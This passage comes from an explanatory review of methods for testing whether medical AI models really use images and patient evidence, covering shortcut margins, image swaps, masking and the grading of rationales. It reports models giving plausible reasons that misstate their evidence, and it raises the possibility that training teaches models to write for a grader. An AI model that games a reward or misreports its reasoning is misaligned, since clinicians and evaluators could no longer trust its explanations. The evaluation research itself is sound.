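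Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer in the key. Models will usually be marked wrong on these, so most of them will remain. If 25 are among the 226 questions kept, the faulty share rises from 3% to 11%. In a separate review of 70 errors on the subset, experts attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or data, more than to any other cause. The sample is too small to estimate how many of the 1,000 questions are faulty, but it suggests that clinicians should check the remaining questions before anyone treats low scores as a sign of poor image reading.

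### Balancing the answers from the start

In *NeuroQA*, Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 56,953 questions about 3D brain MRI scans from 12 datasets. Programs generated the questions from 203 templates, such as "Is the lesion located in the parietal lobe?" The answers came from brain-measurement software, patient records and radiology reports.

When questions are built from templates, a model can score well by learning the usual answer to each template. The researchers deleted templates where one answer was correct more than 95% of the time, and removed some questions from templates where one answer was correct 70% to 95% of the time. Within each dataset, they then made "yes" and "no" equally common for every yes-no template, and spread the correct multiple-choice answers evenly over the four positions. They also removed dataset names from the questions, since the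 name of an Alzheimer's study could reveal a likely diagnosis.

Their text-only baseline always gives the most common answer to a template. Before balancing, it scored above 80%. Afterwards it scored 44.6%, while random guessing would score 39.5%. The difference of 5.1 points is the shortcut margin:

shortcut margin = accuracy without images − accuracy from random guessing

The researchers calculated the same margin for six other benchmarks, using the higher of the scores that this baseline and Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved without images. The last column below applies the earlier correction for guessing, which divides the margin by the difference between 100% and chance accuracy.

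| Benchmark | Chance | Without images | Shortcut margin | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroQA | 39.5% | 44.6% | 5.1 points | 8% |
| PathVQA (yes-no questions) | 50.0% | 63.3% | 13.3 points | 27% |
| 3D-RAD (chest CT) | 45.1% | 68.6% | 23.5 points | 43% |
| MedBookVQA (medical textbooks) | 25.0% | 49.2% | 24.2 points | 32% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20.0% | 46.7% | 26.7 points | 33% |
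| M3D-VQA (3D scans) | 25.0% | 52.0% | 27.0 points | 36% |
| MMMU (health and medicine) | 26.0% | 55.1% | 29.1 points | 39% |

The correction matters because a benchmark with many yes-no questions leaves less room to score above chance. 3D-RAD has the third-smallest margin but the highest corrected figure. NeuroQA is lowest on both measures.

NeuroQA's advantage is smaller on the questions used to score models publicly, where the baseline reaches 49.4%, a margin of 9.9 points. Some of that may be because the baseline took the most common answers from the test questions themselves, which a real model couldn't do. This would explain why it scored 57.4% on yes-no questions, when knowing the usual answers should give about 50%, since "yes" and "no" are equally common across the full benchmark.

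However, the baseline can miss clues that a model could use. It ignores numbers, including the patient ages that the researchers added to thousands of questions on clinicians' advice. A template can have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall even if "yes" is much more common for older patients. A stricter test would train a text-only model on NeuroQA's 40,355 training questions, as Asadi and colleagues did with chest X-ray questions.

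A small shortcut margin doesn't show that a benchmark measures image reading. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 47.5% on the yes-no and multiple-choice questions, below the text-only baseline. Two clinicians still in specialist training averaged 48.9% on a sample of the same question types. Many of the answers depend on exact brain volumes or clinical tests, which a person can't read off a scan. The clinicians averaged only 50% even on the questions that Abbasi and colleagues classed as answerable by looking. With two clinicians and 100 questions, these figures are rough, but they suggest that some questions are too hard to answer from the scan or have unreliable answers.

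Balancing also changes how common a disease appears. If half of the answers to a question about Parkinson's disease are "yes", a model that correctly treats the disease as uncommon will lose points. Some real patterns remain after balancing. Severe white matter damage is rare in healthy people, for example, and the researchers could not remove this pattern without discarding clinically useful questions.

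### What cleaning discards, and how it ages

Suppose a patient has sudden pain and swelling at the base of the big toe, and urate crystals in the joint fluid. The diagnosis is gout regardless of what the X-ray shows, but B-Clean would delete the question if a model answered it correctly without the X-ray. The same method could remove much of the JAMA collection, where the text is usually enough to answer the question.

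The remaining questions would mostly have short or misleading histories. They could be useful for comparing how well models read images, but not for estimating how often a model would be right in a clinic, where good histories are common. Evaluators could keep the text-solvable cases as a separate test of clinical reasoning and report both scores. They could also ask clinicians to mark which questions should need the image before running any models, then delete text-solvable questions only from that group. Asadi and colleagues caution that a high deletion rate doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark's questions are poor or don't need the images.

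Filtering also becomes less effective as newer models are released. MMMU-Pro had already excluded questions that text-only models could solve. Yet in the B-Clean experiment, the three newer models answered between 45% and 50% of its questions correctly without images, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The newer models may have more knowledge, or their training data may have included the questions, since the benchmark is public.

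Repeating B-Clean for every new group of models would deal with this, but each repeat would leave a different set of questions, so scores from different years would not be comparable. Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks. Keeping questions private makes them harder to memorise, but newer models could still get better at using clues in the text.

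## Testing models with the evidence changed

Instead of repairing the questions, an evaluator can keep them and change the evidence so that a different answer becomes right. In the dermatomyositis item, this would mean replacing the photograph of the eyelid rash with one of lichen planus. The five options stay the same, and so does any clue in them. Three things can then happen:

- The model still answers dermatomyositis, because it ignored the photograph or misread the new one.
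- It switches to porphyria. The photograph affected the answer, but the model read it wrongly.
- It switches to lichen planus, which is what a grounded system should do.

A yes-or-no question leaves only one other answer to switch to, so a model that changes its answers at random would often land on the right one and look fairly well grounded. The evaluator therefore also needs a control swap, where the image changes but the right answer doesn't. For example, the evaluator could swap in a photograph of another patient with dermatomyositis, and a grounded model should keep its answer.

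### Swapping chest X-rays

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* reports both kinds of swap on eight open systems. Its 2,548 yes-or-no questions come in three groups. In the first, 1,400 questions ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present, and the answers are split almost evenly between yes and no. In the second, 452 questions ask the same about X-rays on which a radiologist has drawn a box around the finding, so the answer is always yes. In the third, 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. The opposite-label swap covers only the first two groups, 1,852 questions in all, because a sentence has no opposite label.

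For each question that a system got right, they substituted an X-ray from another patient with the same label, and then one from a patient with the opposite label. If *K* is the share of correct answers that the system kept under the same-label swap, and *F* is the share that it changed under the opposite-label swap, then

swap specificity premium = *F* − (1 − *K*)

The term in brackets is how often the system changes its answer when it shouldn't. A system that gives the same answer for every image has *K* = 1 and *F* = 0, so its premium is zero. A system that changes half its answers at random has *K* = *F* = 0.5, so its premium is also zero. A perfect reader has a premium of 1, or 100 points.

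| System | Accuracy | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 points |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 points |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
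| MedGemma 27B (text only) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

RAD-DINO is an image classifier that can't take questions as input, so its accuracy is measured only on the 1,852 questions about findings. The two text-only models have zeros by design because they never receive an X-ray.

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, receives the X-ray but answered yes every time it gave an answer. It still scored 59.7% on the questions about findings, because the finding is present in about 60% of them. Mistral's answers sometimes changed when the image was swapped, but almost as often when the label stayed the same (13.6%) as when it reversed (15.0%). An evaluator who ran only the opposite-label swap would have credited Mistral with a little grounding that it doesn't have.

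The top four systems all use the image, yet they kept between 40.5% and 51.6% of their correct answers after the swap had made those answers wrong. Shortcuts in the wording can't explain this for RAD-DINO, which has no wording to rely on and still kept 40.5%. Misreading the X-rays could explain much of the problem. The average of *K* and *F* is the share of replacement X-rays that a system read correctly, and for these four it is between 61% and 71%. Their balanced accuracy on the original X-rays was between 62.3% and 68.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the share right on "yes" questions and the share right on "no" questions, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The four systems were about as accurate on the replacement X-rays as on the originals, and not very accurate on either.

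All four models still show some sign of default answers. They scored 23 to 26 points higher on same-label replacements than on opposite-label ones, as they would if each tended to answer yes for some findings and no for others. The gap is about as large for RAD-DINO, which has a separate small classifier for each finding, so this kind of default need not come from language.

On the whole set, the text-only MedGemma beat two of the models that received X-rays. On the 452 questions where the answer is always yes, it scored 91.8%, ahead of all three vision-language models that use the image. On the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the X-ray, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's, Qwen's was 7.7 points higher and MedGemma 1.5's only 4.6. This advantage came from the questions about findings. On the report sentences, Gemma and Qwen were within a point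 of the text-only model.

Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. On a separate set of 80 X-rays that all showed the finding, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%.

The audit also shows why swapping an image is easier to interpret than removing it. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that use the image answered no to every question about a finding that they answered at all. They therefore kept the 25% to 41% of their correct answers that had originally been no. Keeping these answers does not show that the models ignored the X-ray, because "no" is also a reasonable answer when asked whether a photograph of a cat shows pneumonia.

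### What a swap really changes

An opposite-label swap works only if the labels are right. Software extracted the labels in this audit from radiology reports, and too few reports ruled out edema (fluid in the lungs). The researchers filled the gap with X-rays labeled "uncertain", some of which may well show edema. If one in ten opposite-label replacements has the same finding as the original, a perfect reader will change only 90% of its answers. Leaving out the finding-absent cases with uncertain labels changed the main measures by at most 2.8 points, so that particular problem looks small. But the radiologists' own scores of 82% and 86% reflect both reading errors and label errors, in unknown proportions, so it would be unfair to expect a system to change 100% of its answers.

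Swapping the image also changes the patient, and with it the devices, the body build and perhaps the hospital. Replacing a pneumonia X-ray with a clear one will often remove a hospital marker too, so a model that relies on the marker will switch to the correct answer for the wrong reason. A good result on this test therefore rules out answering from the question alone, but it doesn't rule out using a shortcut in the image.

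The researchers checked one such feature, the direction of the X-ray beam. Portable machines take the picture from front to back, usually because the patient is too ill to stand, so the view is a clue to the patient's condition. The researchers recalculated the premium on the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original. For the four image users, it fell from between 23 and 42 points to between 16 and 34. The drop may mean that these models relied partly on the view rather than the finding, or those 680 questions may be harder. An evaluator who suspects that models use hospital markers could similarly swap images only between patients of the same hospital.

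### Random swaps and three measures of image use

Zafar and colleagues used a looser test in *Beyond Accuracy*. Because they chose the replacement images at random, their test can show that an answer changed, but not whether it changed correctly. They defined three measures:

visual reliance score = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with the random image

image sensitivity = P(answer with the right image ≠ answer with the random image)

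hallucinated visual reasoning rate = P(the rationale describes the image, and the answer is the same with both images)

For the last of these, software searches the rationale for visual language that isn't in the question, such as "shows", "upper" or "irregular". The table gives averages over four benchmarks with 100 questions each. Both trained versions had been rewarded only for correct answers.

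| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | Visual reliance | Image sensitivity | Hallucinated visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 48.2% | 38% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 50.0% | 40% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 39.8% | 43% |

"Hallucinated" is too strong a word for what the third measure counts. One question asks whether a liver is normal. If the model correctly describes a healthy liver and the random replacement shows another healthy liver, the answer should stay the same, but the measure still counts it as a hallucination. Comparisons also need care because an algorithm in the paper's appendix divides by the number of rationales that describe the image instead of by all answers, which gives rates of 54.5%, 53.4% and 60.9%.

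The first two measures can move in opposite directions, and a little algebra shows why. Let *h* be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the right image, and *w* the share that it gets right only with the random one. Then

visual reliance = *h* − *w*

image sensitivity = *h* + *w* + changes from one wrong answer to another

If *w* falls, visual reliance rises and image sensitivity falls, which may be what happened on VQA-RAD. Training with images raised visual reliance from 9 to 17 points but lowered image sensitivity from 43% to 29%, a drop that Zafar and colleagues describe as a collapse. But if 29 out of 100 answers changed and the net gain was 17, the trained model can have been right with the random image and wrong with the real one on at most 6 questions. For the original model, that number could be as high as 17. The trained model may have become less sensitive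 partly because it made fewer changes that didn't help.

On PathVQA, the text-trained version scored 65% with the wrong slides and 56% with the right ones. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 21 points worse with the right slides to 5 points better, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

It is also not entirely clear which images the models were given. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports the same averages but describes the shuffled image as the original cut into patches and rearranged. But an example in the earlier paper shows an abdominal CT scan replaced by a chest X-ray. The difference matters because a scrambled pathology slide keeps its colours and textures, which a model might still be able to use.

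### What a reward for correct answers teaches

In this kind of training, the model attempts each question several times, and the attempts that earn higher rewards become more likely. With an answer-only reward, an attempt earns 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model can answer 70% of its training questions correctly from their wording and 60% by reading the images. Training then favors answering from the wording, because that is rewarded more often. Reading the image increases the reward only when the wording leads to a wrong answer and the model reads the image correctly. Training on text alone favors the wording even more, because without images the model can only improve at using text.

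One result in the follow-up fits this account. After training with images, accuracy with no image rose from 34.5% to 54.8%, while accuracy with the correct image rose only from 56.5% to 58.8%. This would suggest that most of the gain didn't depend on the image. But with a blank image, accuracy rose by less than three points, from 43.5% to 46.3%. The original model may have been bad at giving a usable answer when the image was missing, which would inflate the 20-point increase. Neither trained version was significantly more accurate than the original with the correct images. The mechanism is plausible, but these 400 questions are weak evidence of the size of its effect.

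The same team also tried rewarding image use directly. Their model, CORAL, received an extra reward of 0.5 whenever its answer changed after the image was swapped for a similar-looking one with a different benchmark answer. Accuracy rose to 63.3%, 6.7 points above the original model (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5). But when the images were shuffled, CORAL gave the same answer 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model, so by that measure it became less sensitive to images.

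The reward design may be partly responsible, because the model earns the reward for any change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. The correct answer may also be the same for both images, since the second image's "different answer" can belong to a different question. For example, if the model is asked whether the liver is normal, and the second image came with the answer "left kidney", the liver in that image could also be normal. The researchers describe no check for this. Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training images. On VQA-RAD, which didn't, the gain was 6 points and within the range of chance.

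### Covering part of the image

Masking changes less than swapping because it removes only the region with the finding and leaves the patient, the hospital and the rest of the scan the same. In the chest X-ray audit, the researchers took the 452 X-rays on which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, blacked out the box, and counted how many correct answers changed. As a control, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirror position on the other side of the chest.

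| System | Changed, finding covered | Changed, other area covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 18.2 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 19.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 4.0 points |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 6.3% | 2.8% | 3.5 points |

(The differences cover only X-rays that a system answered in every version, so Gemma's doesn't quite match its row.)

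The control column is needed because a model may change its answer just because a black rectangle makes the X-ray look odd. This seems to explain most of Qwen's changes. For MedGemma and Gemma, covering the finding clearly mattered more than covering something else.

RAD-DINO had the highest premium in the swap test and can use only the image, yet it kept almost all of its answers when the finding was covered. So an answer that stays the same under masking isn't necessarily a shortcut, because part of the evidence may lie outside the masked box. Fluid in the lungs, for instance, usually shows on both sides, and in 176 of the 452 cases the finding had a second box that stayed visible. When two radiologists rated a sample of 120 boxes, one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

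The two radiologists who read 100 of the masked X-rays changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers when the mask covered the box. The three vision-language models changed between 21% and 28% of theirs on the same X-rays. The radiologists' rates differ by a factor of almost three, so it is hard to tell from them what a well-grounded model should score.

The masks also tended to change answers that were less confident to begin with. Qwen's average confidence was 82% on the correct answers that changed and 94% on those that didn't, and the other three systems that used the images showed the same pattern. A small change to the input can be enough to change a borderline answer. High confidence is therefore no sign that an answer came from the marked region, and a low rate of change may only reflect a system's high confidence.

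*SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) tests models that write whole radiology reports by masking parts of chest X-rays from two collections in which findings are marked with boxes. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding, such as fluid around the lung, after the mask has covered it. In a contextual shortcut, the model stops reporting the fluid when the mask covers something else, such as an enlarged heart, even though the fluid is still visible. Among the eight models tested, the ones that wrote the best reports did not always rely most on the right regions.

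I would expect some of the contextual cases to be harmless, though, 

since a radiologist also reads a faint shadow in the light of everything else on the film. An enlarged heart makes fluid around the lungs more likely, and a doctor who can no longer see the heart has reason to be less sure.

### Measuring shifts that don't change the answer

A model's preference between yes and no can shift a lot without changing its answer. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure the preference itself to look for what they call stable wrongness, wrong answers that a model repeats with confidence whatever the image. Across seven models and three benchmarks, replacing the right image with a random medical one lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 56.0%, but average confidence rose slightly, from 87.1% to 90.1%.

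Their measure, counterfactual answer sensitivity, works in four steps:

1. Ask the question with the real image, and record the model's answer and the probabilities it gives to yes and no.
2. Ask again with no image, a black image, a noisy image and a blurred one.
3. For each altered version, calculate how far support for the original answer moved.
4. Summarise these movements in nine numbers, and feed them to a simple statistical model that estimates the risk that the answer is wrong. Fitting that model takes a set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

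The most useful of the movements is the change in the answer's lead over the opposite answer:

lead = log P(chosen answer) − log P(opposite answer)

shift = lead with the altered image − lead with the real image

Two hypothetical answers are both "yes" with a probability of 95%, a lead of 2.94. With a black image, the first drops to 60%, a lead of 0.41 and a shift of −2.54. The second drops only to 93%, a shift of −0.36. Both answers are still "yes", so comparing only the answers would miss that the first clearly depended more on the image.

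Given one wrong and one right answer, the full measure rated the wrong one as riskier 73.6% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the best method based on asking repeatedly. It also found errors that the repetition method had missed. Among answers that method rated as fairly safe, 31.8% of those flagged by the full measure were wrong, compared with 11.1% of the rest.

Whether the answer stayed the same under the altered images was nearly useless for spotting errors, at 53.8%, where 50% is chance. The riskiest fifth of answers survived the changes less often than the safest fifth (51.0% against 61.3%), contrary to the simple version of the logic. The size of the shift contributed most of the ability to spot errors and reached 71.1% alone. Some of that may reflect ordinary confidence, since an answer that starts with a big lead has more of it to lose.

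The measure detects ungrounded correct answers only indirectly. It learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a right answer reached through a shortcut still counts as right. A low risk score means that the answer is probably correct, but it may still be ungrounded.

### Removing findings from a written case

Text cases have no image to swap, but an evaluator can delete findings from them. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, tested five open language models this way. In their main dataset, DDXPlus, they picked eight findings from each of 500 cases and gave the model every possible combination of them, always with the same list of candidate diagnoses. Each time they recorded

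margin = log P(diagnosis) − log P(its closest competitor)

The effect of one finding is the margin with that finding alone minus the margin with none of the eight. For two findings, A and B, the joint effect is whatever remains after subtracting their separate effects:

joint effect = margin(A and B) − margin(A) − margin(B) + margin(neither)

Suppose the margin for pneumonia is −2 with neither finding, −1 with fever alone, −1 with cough alone and 3 with both. Fever and cough each add 1 alone but add 5 together, so the joint effect is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. The same formula extends to three findings. In DDXPlus, most of the strong effects came from combinations, especially of three findings, and single findings accounted for only 18% of the total strength of the top effects.

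One case involves a patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, whose family history names the disease. Deleting that line lowered Qwen2.5-7B's margin by 9.50. If the margin uses natural logarithms, the odds of myasthenia gravis against its nearest competitor fell by a factor of about 13,000, but Qwen still ranked the disease first. BioMistral-7B's margin fell by 6.13, a factor of about 460 by the same calculation, and the model ranked another diagnosis first.

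Family history is legitimate evidence, but doctors wouldn't let a relative's illness outweigh the patient's own symptoms to that extent. The line probably counts for so much because it contains the name of the answer. Liao and colleagues conclude only that the name inflates the model's confidence, since Qwen reached the answer without it. The margins aren't calibrated probabilities, so the factor of 13,000 measures how strongly the model reacted and shouldn't be read as a likelihood ratio.

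Two other cases show why a strong reaction can't automatically be marked as good or bad. In a case of inguinal hernia (a bulge in the groin), details about a skin rash had a large effect in combination with other findings, which makes no medical sense. Yet deleting them raised the margin for hernia by 2.25, so they weren't supporting the right answer. In a case of lupus, deleting the skin details lowered the margin by 7.50, which is appropriate because rashes are a typical sign of lupus.

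Judging whether an effect is medically valid requires medical knowledge. Five medically trained reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects and found 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects came from a group in which an absent finding had raised the model's support for a diagnosis. In some, "no recent travel" counted in favour of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, or of an asthma attack. The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious effects in the sample, so 11 out of 130 isn't an estimate of how common invalid effects are.

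Deleting findings from a case can itself affect a model's answer, as covering part of an image with a black rectangle can, because a case with most of its findings missing reads oddly. When Liao and colleagues replaced each deleted finding with "not specified", the number of suspicious effects per case fell only slightly for Qwen, from 2.38 to 2.17, but dropped from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral. Nearly all of BioMistral's apparent misuse of evidence therefore depended on how the researchers had hidden the findings.

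Deleting the line "no chest pain" from a case leaves it unclear whether the patient has chest pain. To test whether a model follows the evidence, an evaluator would have to reverse the finding by writing that the patient does have chest pain, and then ask a clinician which diagnosis the altered case supports.

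## Grading the reasons a model gives for a correct answer

An evaluator can also check correct answers by reading the rationale, the explanation the model writes for its answer. This doesn't require running the model again on an altered case, as removing or reversing a finding does. The evaluator splits each rationale into parts, and a clinician or a model grader marks every part.

In the dermatomyositis item, a rationale might contain:

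- a finding, such as "the upper eyelids have a violet rash"
- medical knowledge, such as "this rash is typical of dermatomyositis"
- an inference, such as "dermatomyositis therefore fits better than lichen planus".

Each part can be wrong while the others are right. If the model never received the photograph, it made up the finding, even if the knowledge is accurate and the inference follows. For findings, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) counts a plausible detail about the patient that isn't in the record as unsupported, unless it is a reasonable inference from recorded details.

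The luck rate is then the share of correct answers whose reasons include at least one bad part, so it rises with more parts or a stricter grader.

### Physicians grading GPT-4V

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. It tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones, on 207 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge. The prompt asked the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer, each under its own heading. Nine physicians, one for each specialty, compared the three parts with the journal's explanation and marked each correct, partially correct or incorrect.

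GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% without looking anything up, which is not significantly different, and 95.2% when they could search for information. The physicians found flaws in GPT-4V's rationales for 35.5% of its correct answers, or about 60 out of 169. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of these answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. Counting only the correct answers with flawless rationales lowers GPT-4V's score to about 53%.

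Comparing that 53% with the physicians' 77.8% would be unfair, because nobody graded the physicians' reasons. Doctors who choose the right option can also misdescribe a picture, and Jin and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

Some flaws matter more than others. In one question, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence, but failed to recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. This is a mistake about the image, but hardly a sign that the model guessed. In another question, it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason to exclude Argyll Robertson pupil, which has a similar eye sign but a very different cause. This is closer to a guess, because the model had not ruled out an obvious alternative.

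More recent models also seem to have most trouble with the images. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the MedThinkVQA questions, found errors in 44 of 202 steps of models' reasoning. About 77% of those 44 involved misunderstanding an image and 23% involved reasoning. The models' final accuracy improved when they received radiologists' descriptions of each image, but improved little or fell when they worked from their own descriptions. This suggests that misreading the images made the models' diagnoses less accurate, as well as their explanations.

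### How well physicians agree

Only one physician graded each of GPT-4V's rationales in the main analysis. To check agreement, Jin and colleagues had additional physicians grade the 34 internal medicine questions, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.470 for image descriptions, 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

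Suppose two physicians each pass 75% of the image descriptions. They would agree on 62.5% by chance, so a kappa of 0.47 means they agree on about 80%. They would disagree on roughly 7 of the 34 descriptions, which is a lot when the flaw rate being measured is around 27%. Agreement was lowest on the part of the rationale where the physicians found the most flaws.

The number of flaws found may also depend on the physician's skill. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found flaws in a larger share of the rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.917. If the weaker physicians missed flaws, 35.5% is too low. But each specialty had a different physician and different questions, so the correlation could have other causes. For example, some specialties may have images that are easy for doctors and hard for GPT-4V.

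### Wrong reasons for rejecting an option

Spain's residency exam, the MIR, allows a more detailed check because physicians publish commentaries that explain why individual options are wrong. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 108 MIR questions with these commentaries. Each model had to judge every option, give a one-sentence clinical reason for each judgement, and then state its answer. Llama 3.3 70B compared each reason with the physician's commentary and graded it as the same, different but valid, or wrong. Irrelevant or overly vague reasons counted as wrong.

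The table shows how often a correct answer came with at least one wrong reason for rejecting another option.

| Model | Correct answers graded | With a wrong reason | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% | 27% to 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% | 12% to 29% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% | 9% to 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% | 7% to 24% |

One question describes a former smoker with chronic lung disease and new clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) on the mistaken basis that fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing. It often does. In the commentary, the physician rejects fibrosis because the clubbing appeared too suddenly. MedGemma's mistake didn't affect its answer here, but it could lead to a wrong diagnosis in a patient whose clubbing had developed slowly.

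The models were about as confident in correct answers with a wrong reason as in their other correct answers. Average confidence was between 0.4 percentage points lower and 2.0 points higher when a reason was wrong. The only clear difference was for Qwen3-14B, which was slightly more confident when one of its reasons was wrong. A clinician who double-checked only the low-confidence answers would therefore miss many of these faulty reasons.

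However, the grader marked some correct reasons as wrong, and no physician has checked its grading. One question about diabetic kidney disease includes the false statement that heavy protein loss in the urine is unlikely. Gemma rejected the statement because heavy protein loss is likely, which is also the physician's reason. The grader marked this as wrong, and did the same to two other models. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues warn that the grader can misread a reason that negates a negatively worded option, which inflates the rate for every model.

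Grading errors alone could produce rates like these, even with a fairly accurate grader. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of sound reasons, and an answer has three such reasons, it will flag 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of answers that contain no mistake, which is about the rate for MedGemma and Gemma. The gap between Qwen3-8B and Gemma is harder to explain by grading errors, unless the grader misreads Qwen's writing more often.

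Asking for reasons also changed the answers. Three of the models scored 4 to 5 points lower than when they gave only an option number, and Gemma's accuracy fell from 77% to 62%. Gemma got about 83 of the 108 questions right in the ordinary format but only 67 with reasons, so for at least 16 of the questions it got right in the ordinary format, there are no reasons for a correct answer to grade.

### Comparing a rationale with the patient's record

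*EvidenceRL* replaces the language-model grader with an entailment model, a smaller model that estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The test cases are 1,000 intensive-care patients with heart disease. The model being tested suggests five diagnoses and writes its reasoning, which the researchers score in three steps:

1. Combine the patient's main complaint and recent history with one other section of the record, such as the physical examination or an imaging report. Do this for each section.
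2. For each combination, calculate P(support) − P(contradiction), which gives a score between −1 and 1 for the model's reasoning.
3. Keep the score furthest from zero, with its sign.

If the reasoning scores 0.7 when checked against the examination and −0.8 when checked against the imaging report, its final score is −0.8, so one strong contradiction can outweigh support from the rest of the record. The researchers then place each prediction in one of six cells, based on this score and whether a model grader judged the diagnosis correct.

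| Final score | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (grounded) | Evidence-based | Grounded error |
| From −0.5 to 0.5 (weak) | Weakly supported | Unsupported error |
| Below −0.5 (contradicted) | Lucky guess | Hallucination |

A shortcut answer also counts as a "lucky guess" here if the written reasoning contradicts the record.

The researchers then trained five models with rewards for valid formatting, correct diagnoses and reasoning that the record supports. The reward for supported reasoning had twice the weight of each of the other two. The table compares the models before and after training. The last two columns show shares of correct predictions, and the lucky-guess share is calculated from the published figures.

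| Model | Lucky guesses among all predictions | Lucky guesses among correct predictions | Correct predictions not grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.2% → 3.4% | 14% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% → 7.2% | 24% → 10% | 43.4% → 23.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.9% → 6.6% | 17% → 12% | 34.0% → 23.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.3% → 10.3% | 26% → 18% | 43.7% → 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.7% → 11.4% | 22% → 18% | 36.9% → 31.0% |

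Lucky guesses became less common in every model, and the smallest Llama improved most. Its correct predictions also rose from about 44% to 70% of the total. Part of its gain in grounding came from rewarding correct diagnoses, since its average grounding score rose from 0.45 to 0.56 even without the reward for supported reasoning. Adding that reward raised the score to 0.77 but made the model slightly less accurate.

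But the same entailment model supplied the training reward and produced the scores in the table. Training could have taught the models to write in a way that this entailment model scores highly, whether or not their reasoning improved. The researchers therefore rescored the results with a different entailment model. The share of correct predictions with grounded reasoning still rose for all five models, by 1.0 to 15.5 points, though the gains were generally smaller. The researchers suggest that the second entailment model may be less sensitive because it had no special training on medical text. Clinicians could check whether the reasoning improved by grading a sample from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

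### From criterion to finding to signal

An entailment model can only compare text with text, so it can check a rationale against the written report of a scan but not against the scan itself. The problem is worse for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, because the reference explanations in many datasets come from language models that received the diagnosis but not the recording. A rationale that repeats the textbook description of the disease will match such a reference even if the patient's ECG shows something different.

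*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) avoids grading free text by using a series of questions with fixed answers. It has over 6,400 samples covering 17 diagnoses. Software measures the waves in each recording and works out which findings support or rule out the diagnosis, following rules that three specialists approved. The specialists also checked 147 representative samples.

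The model first has to say whether the ECG shows a certain diagnosis, such as complete left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal that triggers the heart's left main chamber. Then it goes through four steps for each finding that the diagnosis requires:

1. Choose the criterion to check, for instance whether the QRS complex (the spike produced when the main chambers contract) lasts too long.
2. Decide whether this ECG shows the finding.
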